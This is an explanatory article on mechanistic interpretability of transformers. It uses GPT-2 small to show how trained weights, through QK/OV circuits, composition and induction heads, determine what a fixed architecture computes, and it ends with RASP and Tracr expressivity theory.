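# Transformer Parameters as Circuits: How Trained Weights Determine What a Fixed Architecture Computes

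## What is fixed in a transformer, and what does training set?

A transformer is a neural network that makes a prediction from a sequence of items, usually fragments of text. A team at Google introduced it in 2017 for translation. Most large language models now use a simplified form, the decoder-only or GPT-style transformer, which takes in text and assigns a probability to every fragment that could come next.

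A transformer's architecture and its weights determine those probabilities. The designers choose the architecture, which consists of a list of operations, their order and the sizes of the matrices they use. Training sets the weights, also called parameters, which are the numbers in those matrices and stay the same while the finished model runs. With random weights, the model performs as many multiplications as a trained one, in the same order, but outputs noise.

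Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how particular weights produce particular behaviour. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this work to reverse-engineering a compiled program into human-readable source code. GPT-2 small is a convenient example of what there is to reverse-engineer. It is the smallest of the four GPT-2 sizes OpenAI introduced in 2019 and is tiny by 2026 standards, but anyone can download its weights, and later GPT-style models keep its basic layout.

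### One forward pass

A forward pass is one run of the model from input to output probabilities. Before it starts, a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a list of 50,257. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-2, Radford, Wu and colleagues built this list with byte pair encoding, which starts from the 256 possible bytes, counts how often sequences occur, and merges frequent ones into longer entries. Training the model doesn't change the list.

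The network first looks up each input token in a table with 768 columns and 50,257 rows, one for each token in the vocabulary. To that token's row, it adds the row for the token's position from a second table, which has one row for each of the 1,024 possible positions. The result is a vector of 768 numbers that encodes the token and its position. The designers fixed the dimensions of both tables and the addition, and training set all the entries in the tables.

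That vector is the start of the residual stream, the running vector that the model keeps for each token. Twelve layers follow. Each contains an attention block and then an MLP (a multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward network), and each block computes a new vector from the stream and adds it back in:

stream after a layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states formally that, in this design, the components have no channel between them other than the residual stream. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the additive updates as preserving information, which accumulates with depth. Information is preserved only by default, though, because a later block can add the negative of what an earlier block wrote. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some MLP neurons and attention heads do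 this, which would free up room in the stream.

Each block starts by normalising its input. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the 768 numbers, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each number by its own scale and adds its own shift. The formula is fixed, and training sets the 768 scales and 768 shifts. Llama 2 skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square instead (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*).

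Attention is the only step that moves information between tokens. Each attention block in GPT-2 small has 12 heads, which run in parallel with separate weights. For every token, a head multiplies the normalised stream by one learned matrix to get a query and by another to get a key, each 64 numbers long. The score between the current token and an earlier one is the dot product of the current token's query with the earlier token's key, divided by 8 (the square root of 64). Hugging Face's *GPT-2*, the page that accompanies the public weights, describes a mask that stops the prediction at any position from using later tokens.

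The softmax function, which contains no learned numbers, turns the scores into proportions by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. These proportions are called the attention pattern. The head multiplies each token's normalised stream by a third learned matrix to get a value of 64 numbers, then averages the values using the attention pattern as weights. It multiplies the average by a fourth learned matrix to get back to 768 numbers and adds the result to the current token's stream. The first two matrices act together as a QK matrix, which determines how much the head copies from each token, and the last two act as an OV matrix, which determines what it copies.

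The MLP transforms each token's vector separately. According to Modular's *Feed-forward network (MLP)*, GPT-2 uses a learned matrix to expand the vector from 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a fixed function called GELU to each number, and uses a second learned matrix to project the result back to 768. GELU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones to nearly zero. Each of the 3,072 intermediate values is a neuron. Ferrando and colleagues describe a neuron's weights as one column of the first matrix, which is a pattern to match against the stream, and one row of the second, which is the vector the neuron adds to the stream in proportion to its activation.

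One more normalisation follows the twelfth layer. The unembedding matrix then turns each token's 768 numbers into 50,257 scores, called logits, one for each entry in the vocabulary, and a final softmax converts these scores into probabilities. To generate text, software picks a token according to the probabilities at the final position, appends it to the input and runs the model again.

### Where the 124 million parameters sit

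| Step | The designer fixes | Training sets | Parameters in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | Lookup; 50,257 × 768 table | Every entry | 38,597,376 |
| Position embedding | Lookup and addition; 1,024 × 768 table | Every entry | 786,432 |
| Attention, 12 layers | 12 heads of width 64, mask, division by 8, softmax | Query, key, value and output matrices, with biases | 28,348,416 |
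| MLP, 12 layers | Width 3,072, GELU | Both matrices, with biases | 56,669,184 |
| Normalisation, 25 places | Subtraction of the mean, division by the standard deviation | Scales and shifts | 38,400 |
| Unembedding | Reuse of the token table, final softmax | Nothing further | 0 |
| Total | | | 124,439,808 |

The total matches the one from *GPT-2 Parameter Counter*, an interactive calculator, for the same settings. Radford and colleagues reported 117 million parameters for this model, and that figure still circulates, but OpenAI later noted in its code repository that the original counts were wrong.

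In each layer, the 12 heads' query matrices combine into a single 768 × 768 matrix, and the key, value and output matrices each combine the same way. These four matrices hold 2,359,296 parameters, and the biases (learned constants that the model adds after a multiplication) bring the attention block's total to 2,362,368. The MLP has two matrices of 768 × 3,072 and, with its biases, 4,722,432 parameters, about twice as many as the attention block. Across the whole model, the MLPs hold 46% of the parameters and attention holds 23%.

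The token table holds another 31% of the parameters, but its share shrinks in larger models because the table grows in proportion to the width of the stream, while the matrices inside a layer grow with the square of the width. In the largest GPT-2, which has the same vocabulary but 48 layers and a width of 1,600, the table holds about 5% of the parameters. GPT-2 also reuses the token embedding as the unembedding matrix. With a separate unembedding matrix, GPT-2 small would have 163 million parameters.

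### Why "just matrix multiplication" is wrong

Matrix multiplication takes up most of a language model's computing time, but the common description of the model as "just matrix multiplication" is wrong about what it computes. If a network multiplies its input *x* by a constant matrix *W₁* and then by a constant matrix *W₂*, the result (*xW₁*)*W₂* equals *x*(*W₁W₂*), and *W₁W₂* is itself a single constant matrix. A hundred layers of this kind can therefore compute nothing that one layer cannot. Adding each result back to the stream does not help, since *x* + *xW₁* is also *x* times a constant matrix.

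Elhage and colleagues analysed the extreme case of a transformer with no layers, in which the embedding feeds straight into the unembedding. The product of the two matrices is a table that gives, for each current token, a score for every possible next token. At best, the table can approximate bigram statistics, which measure how often one token follows another, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

Three parts of GPT-2 keep its matrices from collapsing into a single matrix, and the MLP is the easiest to see. A miniature MLP with one number *x* as input and two neurons shows how. Its first weights are 1 and −1, which give *x* and −*x*. It then applies ReLU, a simpler function than GPT-2's GELU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Its output weights are 1 and 1, so it adds the two results. The output is the absolute value of *x*, so 3 and −3 both give 3. No single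 matrix can do that, because a matrix that sends 3 to 3 must send −3 to −3.

Normalisation can't be written as multiplication by a constant matrix, because it divides each vector by that vector's own standard deviation. Doubling every number in the vector leaves the normalised result almost unchanged, whereas a constant matrix would double the output. Ferrando and colleagues note that if one treats the standard deviation as a constant, the remaining operations in normalisation can be folded into the next weight matrix.

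Attention is the largest departure. The attention pattern is a matrix with a row for each receiving token and a column for each source token, and the model multiplies the values by it just as it multiplies vectors by weights. But the model computes this matrix from the input and discards it afterwards, instead of storing it as a parameter. On an input of the full 1,024 tokens, the 144 heads of GPT-2 small compute about 75.6 million such entries, nearly as many as there are weights in its 12 layers.

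In a thought experiment, Elhage and colleagues consider transformers with attention but no MLPs or normalisation. If we run such a model once, record every attention pattern, and run it again with those patterns frozen, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens. The model's only nonlinearity is therefore in how it computes the patterns. Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii (2024) write in *Formulation*, a set of class notes, that all the operations in the layer except the softmax are linear. That is slightly too strong. Even without the softmax, a head would multiply scores that depend on the input by values that also depend on the input, and a linear function contains no such products, so the head is linear only when its attention pattern is fixed.

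In short, a transformer multiplies by learned matrices and by matrices it computes anew for each input, with a few fixed nonlinear functions applied in between.

### How training sets the numbers

Training begins with small random numbers in the matrices. The model runs on a passage of real text, and at every position the training software compares the predicted probabilities with the token that came next. The loss at that position, measured in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. The loss is 0.69 nats for a probability of one half and zero for a probability of one. A model that spreads its probability evenly over GPT-2's vocabulary has a loss of 10.82 nats, which is roughly the loss of an untrained model.

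Papers often report perplexity instead, which is *e* raised to the average loss. Radford and colleagues measured a perplexity of 37.50 for GPT-2 small on WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles, and 17.48 for the largest GPT-2. These correspond to average losses of 3.62 and 2.86 nats per word. Because the scale is logarithmic, the larger model gave the correct word about twice the probability that GPT-2 small did, as a geometric average.

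Training adjusts the weights by gradient descent. Backpropagation computes how much the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, and an optimiser moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The cycle then repeats with the next batch of text. *microgpt learning guide*, a walk-through of a very small GPT by the programmer Andrej Karpathy, shows this cycle in a few lines of code: softmax, negative log probability, backward pass, update. The code does not specify grammar, arithmetic or any other procedure. Any procedure the trained weights carry out developed through steps that lowered the loss.

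### In what sense the weights are a program

A comment in Karpathy's code, which *The Illustrated MicroGPT* reproduces, describes the model as a stateless function from a token sequence and parameters to logits. With the parameters held constant, the function is a procedure that acts on text. This procedure is the program that the weights determine, and the architecture acts as the processor that runs it.

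For example, the two-neuron MLP computes the absolute value of *x* when both output weights are 1. Changing the second output weight to −1 makes it return *x* unchanged, though it still performs the same operations in the same order.

The program analogy has limits. Nobody wrote the program, and one pass has a fixed number of layers however hard the problem is, which restricts what it can compute. Different weight settings can also implement the same program. Reordering the 3,072 neurons of an MLP, with each neuron's column and row moved together, can change the position of every number in the MLP's matrices without changing the output. A weight's effect therefore depends on the weights before and after it, so it means little in isolation.

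Researchers mostly study programs in parts called circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's components, with the connections between them, that together perform an identifiable computation. Researchers usually describe what passes along those connections in terms of features. A feature is a direction in the space of the network's internal vectors that represents one property of the input, such as the text being in French. A component can measure how strongly that property is present by taking the dot product of an internal vector with the feature's direction.

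A stream of 768 numbers has at most 768 directions at right angles to one another. GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons that read from and write to this stream, 48 times as many. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions by letting their directions overlap. For example, three features can share a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart, but a component that measures one of them then picks up −0.5 whenever another is present at full strength. Superposition works well when few features are active at once.

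Researchers use ablation to test whether a component matters. They replace its output with zeros, or with its average over many inputs, then run the model again and compare the loss. If removing a head raises the loss by half a nat on repeated names and has no effect elsewhere, the head is probably involved in processing repeated names, though this result doesn't show what the head computes. A small effect is harder to interpret because two heads can perform the same function, and removing only one of them may then change the loss very little.

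## How do the weights decide which information moves where?

Information moves between tokens only through attention heads, so a head's learned matrices determine both which tokens it takes information from and what information it moves. Elhage and colleagues showed how to read both from the weights. They trained transformers with no MLPs and at most two attention layers, usually with 12 heads of width 64 per layer, as in GPT-2 small. Their algebra also leaves out biases and normalisation. Attention is easiest to follow without these parts, but full language models have all of them, and some of the algebra fails when they are included.

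### A head as two matrices

Let *xᵢ* be the stream vector of token *i*, a row of 768 numbers, and let *Q*, *K*, *V* and *O* be a head's query, key, value and output matrices. The score between token *i* and an earlier token *j* is then

score(*i*, *j*) = (*xᵢQ*) · (*xⱼK*) / 8 = *xᵢ* (*QK*ᵀ) *xⱼ*ᵀ / 8

The raised T swaps a matrix's rows and columns. The product *QK*ᵀ is the head's QK matrix. Softmax turns the scores into proportions *aᵢⱼ*, and the head adds this vector to token *i*'s stream:

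output(*i*) = Σⱼ *aᵢⱼ xⱼ* (*VO*)

The product *VO* is called the OV matrix. The letters are in the opposite order because Elhage and colleagues write vectors as columns, which reverses the order of multiplication. Below, QK and OV in upright letters each stand for one matrix.

Only the two products affect what the head does. For example, doubling every number in *Q* and halving every number in *K* changes 98,304 parameters but not the head's behaviour. Software still keeps the four matrices separate because multiplying by the full 768 × 768 products would be much slower.

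Each product has 589,824 entries but a rank of at most 64, so a head can read from at most 64 independent directions in the stream and write to at most 64. Two heads can therefore use separate directions and have no effect on each other, even though both add to the same vector.

The QK matrix has no influence on what the head copies once the proportions are set. If two later tokens give the same proportion to the same source, they receive the same vector from it.

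### One head, worked by hand

This example uses a vocabulary of two tokens, a and b, represented by the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). These are one-hot vectors, which have a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The input is "a b a", and we want the output at the last position of a single head with 2 × 2 matrices. To keep the numbers simple, we skip dividing the scores and adding the output to the stream.

Suppose every entry of QK is zero and OV is the identity matrix, which copies a vector unchanged. All three scores are then zero, so softmax gives each token one third. The output is the average of the three tokens, two thirds a and one third b.

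If QK is now 4 times the identity, the last token's scores with the three tokens are 4, 0 and 4, because the last token is a. Since *e*⁴ is about 54.6 and *e*⁰ is 1, the proportions are 54.6/110.2, 1/110.2 and 54.6/110.2, or about 0.495, 0.009 and 0.495, so the output is almost all a. If OV then swaps the two coordinates, the head still attends to the a's but its output is almost all b.

| QK | OV | Attention to a, b, a | Output: a | Output: b |
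|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Identity | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| 4 × identity | Identity | 0.495, 0.009, 0.495 | 0.991 | 0.009 |
| 4 × identity | Swap | 0.495, 0.009, 0.495 | 0.009 | 0.991 |
| 4 × swap | Identity | 0.018, 0.965, 0.018 | 0.035 | 0.965 |

Every row uses the same multiplications in the same order, but the different weights make the head compute different things. With zero QK, the head takes an average. The second row's head attends to tokens like the current one and copies them, while the third row's head attends to the same tokens and outputs the opposite.

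The head in the last row attends to tokens that differ from the current one and copies them unchanged. On "a b a", its output is nearly the same as that of the third row's head. On "a a a", the third row's head outputs b. For the last row's head, there is no different token to attend to, so it averages the three tokens and outputs a. Two heads can therefore produce similar outputs on one input without running the same program.

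### One layer: skip-trigrams

A real model has an embedding table *E* before its heads and an unembedding matrix *U* after them. In a one-layer model without MLPs, the final stream at each position is the token's own embedding plus the outputs of the heads. Multiplication distributes over addition, so multiplying this sum by *U* gives a separate term for each part:

logits(*i*) = *tᵢ* *EU* + Σₕ Σⱼ *aʰᵢⱼ* *tⱼ* *E* OVₕ *U*

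Here *t* is a token's one-hot vector and *h* indexes the heads. Elhage and colleagues call this rewriting path expansion, because each term corresponds to one pathway from an input token to the output. The first term is the direct pathway, which skips every head, and it is the only term in the zero-layer model. In larger models it tends to supply the bigram statistics that the other terms don't capture.

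Each remaining term contains a table, *E* OVₕ *U*, with a row for every token the head could attend to and a column for every token that could come next. The matching table for the scores, *E* QKₕ *E*ᵀ, has an entry for each pair of current and earlier tokens. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, each table has about 2.5 billion entries, which refer to actual tokens rather than unlabeled coordinates of the stream.

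A pair of entries, one from each table, describes a skip-trigram, which consists of an earlier source token, the current token, and a possible next token whose logit the head changes. In "keep … in mind", for example, the head attends from "in" back to "keep" and raises the logit of "mind". Elhage and colleagues found many such patterns by searching for large entries. One links "Israel" and a later "K" to "nes", as in Knesset, the name of Israel's parliament.

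The attention heads mostly copied tokens. The OV table raised the logit of whichever token the head attended to, and the QK table directed attention to tokens that could plausibly come next. Some of this copying made up for the tokenizer splitting the same word in different ways. " Ralph" with a leading space can be one token, while "Ralph" without it splits into "R" and "alph". Some heads attended from "R" to an earlier " Ralph" and raised the logit of "alph".

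Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues to measure copying across a whole table. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only multiplies by a number, called its eigenvalue. A positive eigenvalue of the OV table means that some combination of tokens raises the logits of the same combination. Random matrices have as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, but 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model had mostly positive ones. This is good evidence of copying but not proof, because a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower some tokens' own logits.

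The formula also predicts a specific kind of mistake. A head that raises "mind" after "keep … in" and "bay" after "keep … at" must also raise "bay" after "keep … in" and "mind" after "keep … at", because its OV table has only one row for "keep". That row applies whenever the head attends to "keep", whether the current token is "in" or "at". Elhage and colleagues often saw such errors in the weights, though they didn't measure how much the errors increased the model's loss.

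A few heads depended mainly on position. These models add a different pattern of sine waves for each position just before computing queries and keys. Shifting a pattern by one position is the same as rotating it, so a QK matrix that includes the right rotation gives the highest score to the previous token, whatever that token is.

Elhage and colleagues compare understanding a one-layer model this way to understanding a very large database, where no part of the procedure is mysterious but nobody can hold all the entries in mind. The entries also need careful interpretation. A head may have a zero where another head already does the job, and scores for different current tokens aren't directly comparable because softmax normalises each token's scores separately.

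### Virtual weights

A head in layer 1 and a component in layer 5 have an implied connection through the residual stream, though no learned matrix connects them directly. The product of the head's output weights and the later component's input weights gives the strength of this connection, and Elhage and colleagues call its entries virtual weights.

Suppose a neuron in an early layer writes (2, 1, 0) to a three-number stream when it activates fully. A later neuron with input weights (1, 0, 3) receives 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 + 0 × 3 = 2, so the virtual weight between the two neurons is 2. Another later neuron, with input weights (1, −2, 3), receives 2 − 2 + 0 = 0. It has no direct connection to the first neuron, even though it reads both of the nonzero numbers that neuron wrote, because their contributions cancel.

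Virtual weights are easier to interpret than the stream's own coordinates. Rotating the stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, changes all the coordinates but not the virtual weights or the model's behaviour. But a non-zero virtual weight isn't always useful, since features in superposition can create one by accident. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) mentions an analysis that corrects for this interference.

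### Two layers: composition

In a two-layer model, second-layer heads can use what first-layer heads wrote. With just one head per layer, the expansion, which Ferrando and colleagues also write out, has four terms when the attention patterns are left out of the notation:

*xU* + *x* OV₁ *U* + *x* OV₂ *U* + *x* OV₁ OV₂ *U*

The first term is the direct pathway, the middle two are pathways through one head each, and the last is the pathway through both heads. With 12 heads per layer, there are one direct pathway, 24 pathways through a single head, and 144 through one head in each layer.

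The last type comes from V-composition, in which a later head's value matrix reads what an earlier head wrote. The two heads then act as one virtual attention head, whose attention pattern is the product of their patterns and whose OV matrix is the product of their OV matrices. If each attends to the previous token, together they carry information forward by two positions. Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that attended one token back but none that attended two tokens back. They suggest that virtual heads may carry information across two positions instead.

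Composition can also change where a later head attends. In Q-composition, the later head's query matrix reads an earlier head's output at the current token. In K-composition, its key matrix reads an earlier head's output at the source token. Both change the attention pattern rather than adding terms to the logits, so seeing them requires expanding the attention scores as well. A second-layer score is the product of the current token's stream vector, the QK matrix and the source token's stream vector. Each stream vector is the sum of 13 parts, the embedding and the outputs of 12 first-layer heads, so one score expands into 13 × 13 = 169 terms.

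Elhage and colleagues measured composition from the weights alone. For V-composition, for example, they took the norm of OV₁ OV₂ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), divided it by the product of the norms of OV₁ and OV₂, and subtracted the value expected for random matrices of the same shape. Their published figure for a two-layer model showed only K-composition, between several second-layer heads and one first-layer head that mainly attended to the previous token.

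That figure was wrong because the software used to compute it had rearranged the matrices to save time, in a way that preserves eigenvalues but not norms. The corrected version still shows strong K-composition with the previous-token head, but also more composition elsewhere. Two of the second-layer heads also depended on a head that attended to the last several tokens.

Did the 144 virtual heads matter? Each one might be negligible and the total still large, so Elhage and colleagues removed whole groups of pathways:

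1. They ran the model and recorded every attention pattern.
2. They ran it again with those patterns forced, saved the heads' outputs and kept them out of the stream. This left only the direct pathway.
3. They ran it a third time with the saved outputs in the stream in place of fresh ones. This added the single-head pathways, because the saved outputs came from embeddings alone.
4. One more run, with outputs saved in the third, added the pathways through two heads.

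The fall in loss at each stage measures what the new pathways contribute. The virtual heads contributed little, while the single-head pathways through the second layer mattered most. The forced patterns already contained the effects of Q- and K-composition, so the test doesn't show that composition as a whole was unimportant. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) ablates the three kinds of composition separately to find which pathways a two-layer model needs.

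### The induction head

The second-layer heads with strong K-composition turned out to be induction heads. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that came after it. If "red fox" appears once and "red" appears again, the head raises the logit of "fox".

A one-layer model can't, in general, use an earlier "red fox" to predict "fox" when "red" appears again. Its attention score between the current "red" and the earlier "fox" depends only on those two tokens and perhaps their positions, and the "fox" embedding contains no record of the word before it. The model may still copy "fox" if foxes are often red in the training text, but it would do so whether or not "red" had come before "fox" in this passage.

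In a two-layer model, a previous-token head supplies the missing record of which token came before each position. Suppose the input is a start marker followed by "the red fox saw the red", with each word a single token.

| Position | Token | Record of the previous token | Score from the final "red" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start marker | none | 0 |
| 2 | the | start marker | 0 |
| 3 | red | the | 0 |
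| 4 | fox | red | 6 |
| 5 | saw | fox | 0 |
| 6 | the | saw | 0 |
| 7 | red | the | 0 |

1. *The previous-token head.* At each position, a first-layer head attends one token back and adds a version of that token to the stream. At position 4 the stream now contains "fox" and, in other directions, a record of "red".
2. *Key composition.* The second-layer head computes its query at position 7 from the token "red". Its key matrix reads the records of previous tokens, so the key at position 4 also represents "red". The two match, and the score is high.
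3. *Copying.* The second-layer head's OV matrix reads the token at position 4, which is "fox", and raises the logit of "fox" at position 7.

With the illustrative score of 6, softmax gives position 4 about 98.5% of the attention. If we removed the previous-token head, all seven scores in this simplified example would be zero, and each position would get one seventh.

The important term in the expansion of the score is

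*xᵢ* QK₂ (*xⱼ₋₁* OV₁)ᵀ / 8

The query comes from the current token *i*, and the key comes from the token before source *j*, which the previous-token head has copied to *j*. For induction, this query-key term must be large when the two tokens are the same, and OV₂ must copy the token at *j*.

Elhage and colleagues checked both requirements with eigenvalues, and both measures were strongly positive for all the induction heads. The check wasn't circular, because the strong K-composition they had used to pick out these heads could just as well have come with negative eigenvalues. They also ran the model on random tokens that repeated three times, so that it couldn't rely on ordinary statistics about which words go together. The induction heads still attended to the token after the earlier copy. When there is no earlier copy, these heads attend to the start marker, whose value vector is small,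 and so add almost nothing.

*An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) reduces the mechanism to a few lines of code, with one matrix that shifts every token back by one and an identity matrix that matches tokens. The code contains only the useful term of the score, whereas the weights of a trained model must also keep the other terms small enough that this one dominates.

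More recent measurements show this also happening in masked diffusion models, which fill in hidden tokens and can use the text on both sides of a gap. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) splits the scores of induction heads in six such models into their terms. Some heads match on the previous token and others on the next one. In both cases, both the query and the key come from a first-layer head, since the hidden position has no visible token to match. The term that combines this query and key adds between 2.7 and 8.3 to the score before softmax, while every other term stays below 2.4. A difference of 2.7 between two scores makes one token's share of attention about 15 times the other's.

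The two-head version is the minimal one. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in larger models that match several preceding tokens, or match similar tokens instead of identical ones. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Olsson and colleagues later found that induction heads emerge abruptly in training. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) suggests that some attention computations may be spread over several heads.

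### How many pathways are there?

In an attention-only model with fixed attention patterns, a pathway has 13 options at each layer: it can go through one of 12 heads or skip them all. Over 12 layers, the number of pathways is

13¹² = 23,298,085,122,481

or about 2.3 × 10¹³. That would be the count for GPT-2 small without its MLPs and normalisation, and it doesn't even distinguish between the tokens at which a pathway can start.

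*Attention is not all you need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021) derived this decomposition before Elhage and colleagues applied it to interpretability. It writes each pathway as a product of attention patterns, which depend on the input, and a product of fixed weight matrices. With 12 heads in each of *L* layers, C(*L*, *l*) × 12ˡ pathways pass through exactly *l* heads, where C(*L*, *l*) is the number of ways to choose *l* layers from *L*. With 12 layers, about 77% of all pathways pass through 11 or 12 heads.

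Most pathways through a model's attention heads probably contribute little. Dong and colleagues trained six-layer models with two or three heads per layer on three small tasks, then measured how well random sets of pathways of a given length could do each task alone. Long pathways did little better than guessing, while pathways through a single head reached accuracies above 0.8 at memorising labels, 0.6 at sorting letters and 0.65 at finding which points lie on the outer boundary of a set.

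These models are tiny, and the test may underestimate the importance of long pathways that only correct shorter ones. Pathway length also understates the depth of a computation. The copying step of an induction head is a single-head pathway in the logits, but it depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer. That earlier head acts through the attention pattern, so pathway length doesn't count it.

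Training can't adjust the pathways one at a time, because all 2.3 × 10¹³ of them share 144 OV matrices. Each head lies on one thirteenth of the pathways, or about 1.8 × 10¹², and a change to its OV matrix changes all of those.

### What MLPs and normalisation do to the sum

The expansion works only if contributions can be processed separately and the results added, and an MLP's activation function makes this impossible. Suppose one pathway adds 3 to a neuron's input and another adds −2. Under ReLU, the separate results are 3 and 0, for a total of 3. But the neuron receives both contributions at once, so its input is 1 and its output is 1. There is no unique way to divide that output between the two pathways.

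Part of the algebra still applies to the inputs and outputs of neurons. In a one-layer model with an MLP, Elhage and colleagues expand each neuron's input just as they expand the logits. If *w* is the neuron's column of input weights, *Ew* gives the effect of each possible current token, and *E* OVₕ *w* gives the effect of each token that head *h* might attend to. The last MLP's output is also linear in its neurons' activations, so multiplying a neuron's output weights by *U* shows which tokens it promotes. In deeper networks, one layer of neurons feeds another, so a single sum no longer runs from the input tokens to the logits.

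MLPs hold about two thirds of the parameters in a typical layer, so attention-only circuits can't explain most of a language model. Elhage and colleagues add that these circuits can explain even less than the remaining third, because many attention heads exchange information with MLPs.

Normalisation causes a milder problem because it divides by a standard deviation that depends on everything written to the stream so far. If one head's output doubles that standard deviation, it halves what every other pathway delivers to the next component.

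Researchers often treat the divisor as a constant anyway. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured the error this causes in direct logit attribution, a common method that estimates a head's direct effect on the logits by multiplying its output by the unembedding matrix. They compared these estimates with the true direct effects, found by subtracting each head's output from the final stream and normalising again. In GPT-2 small, the average error was 49% of the average true effect.

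They also trained GPT-2 models to work without the division. They replaced one divisor at a time with a fixed average and trained briefly after each replacement, because removing all the divisions at once ruined the model. On text like its training data, the altered GPT-2 small had a loss 0.07 nats higher than a copy that kept standard normalisation and received the same extra training. For the largest GPT-2, the difference was 0.03 nats. The attribution error in the altered GPT-2 small fell to zero, as expected from the algebra.

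However, the replacement raised the average loss of the largest altered model from about 2.4 to 130 nats on The Pile, a broader collection of text. A very small number of passages caused the increase, and the median loss barely changed. Some of these passages contained tokens, such as control characters, that were absent from the extra training text. Still, the overall results suggest that little of GPT-2's ordinary language modelling depends on the division. No comparable replacement exists for the nonlinear function in MLPs.

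### One rule, many routes

The weights contain a rule for scoring positions rather than a list of fixed routes such as "copy from position 4 to position 7", so the route depends on the input. In the worked example with 4 × identity as the QK matrix, the head attends almost entirely to positions 1 and 3 on the input "a b a". On "a b b", the same matrix sends almost all the attention to positions 2 and 3. If two extra words come before "the red fox saw the red", the induction head copies from position 6 instead of position 4, using the same weights.

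If we fix the route for one input, the computation along it is linear. Golden (2025) demonstrated this in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* for complete language models with up to 70 billion parameters, including their MLPs and normalisation. Golden ran a model on a passage and froze three sets of numbers at the values they took on that passage: the attention proportions, the divisors in normalisation, and the factor that makes each activation function nonlinear. For instance, the Swish function multiplies *x* by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on *x*, and Golden treated that number as a constant.

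This left one matrix for each input token. Multiplying each token's embedding by its matrix and adding the results reproduced the model's final vector with a relative error of about one in a million. This close match was expected, because Golden had frozen everything that makes these models nonlinear, and the method relies on the models having no biases. But the matrices were different for every input sequence and had to be computed again from the weights each time. They didn't give a close match even for slightly different embeddings, so each set of matrices describes only what the model computes on one particular input.

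The same limit applies to attention patterns, which researchers often display as a record of what a head does. In the induction circuit, the previous-token head's pattern shows attention to the token before, on any text. It doesn't show that a head in the next layer uses the copied token as a key. To see that connection, one has to multiply the previous-token head's OV matrix by the later head's QK matrix, or change the first head's output and see where the second attends.

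## Which programs can a fixed stack of layers compute in one pass?

An induction head works on passages of different lengths because its weights encode a rule rather than a list of positions. But a transformer's layers can't carry out every rule. Researchers who study expressivity try to determine whether any setting of a given design's weights solves a task. They usually require a single setting to be right at every input length, because a big enough network can memorise all the answers at one short length. The existence of such a setting doesn't mean that training would reach it.

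Most of this theory concerns yes-or-no questions about strings of symbols. Two examples are majority (whether a string of 0s and 1s contains more 1s than 0s) and parity (whether the number of 1s is even). A person could answer either by keeping a tally, but parity is much harder than majority for a transformer.

### Programs written for a transformer

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Each variable is a sequence with one value per token. Elementwise operations change each value separately, as an MLP does. The "select" operation compares every pair of positions and marks the pairs that meet a condition, as an attention head's QK matrix does. For each position, the "aggregate" operation then averages the values at the positions paired with it. RASP has no loops whose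 length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

A RASP program that reverses "abc" works in two stages. It models a transformer without a mask, so every position can use every other.

1. The program makes a sequence with 1 at the first position and 0 elsewhere, and averages it over all positions. The result is 1/3, and an elementwise operation inverts this to get the length, 3.
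2. Counting from 0, position *i* selects position 3 − *i* − 1 and copies its token. Position 0 therefore receives "c".

The second stage needs the result of the first, so the program takes two layers with one head each. When Weiss and colleagues trained transformers on the task, models of that size reached an average accuracy of 99.9%, while one-layer models reached 23.1%. But a RASP program shows only that a certain number of layers is enough. The sorting program also used two layers, yet one-layer models sorted with 99% accuracy, apparently by counting how often each token in a small alphabet occurred.

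Weiss and colleagues' software calculated how many layers and heads a program needs but did not produce weights. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) wrote Tracr, a compiler that produces them. Tracr first builds a graph of the program's operations and lists the values each variable can take. It then translates each elementwise operation into an MLP and each select-aggregate pair into an attention head, with the selection in the QK matrix and the aggregation in the OV matrix. Finally, it assigns the MLPs and heads to layers, gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream, and factors the QK and OV matrices into the usual query, key, value and output matrices.

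One of their examples computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". The compiled model's stream has 14 numbers per token, 12 of which encode the input. An MLP sets the thirteenth to show whether the token is "x", and a head averages that number over the earlier positions and writes the result to the fourteenth. The compiler records what every number means, so nobody has to reverse-engineer the model.

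Tracr's weights work only for a finite vocabulary, inputs up to a maximum length chosen in advance, and a model without normalisation. RASP also assumes more than a standard transformer can do. Yang and Chiang (2024) point out in *Counting Like Transformers* that RASP's selections can use any comparison, whereas attention scores are dot products, and that RASP's elementwise operations can be any computable function. A RASP selection also ignores unselected positions completely, while softmax always gives them some attention.

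### Majority as a counting program

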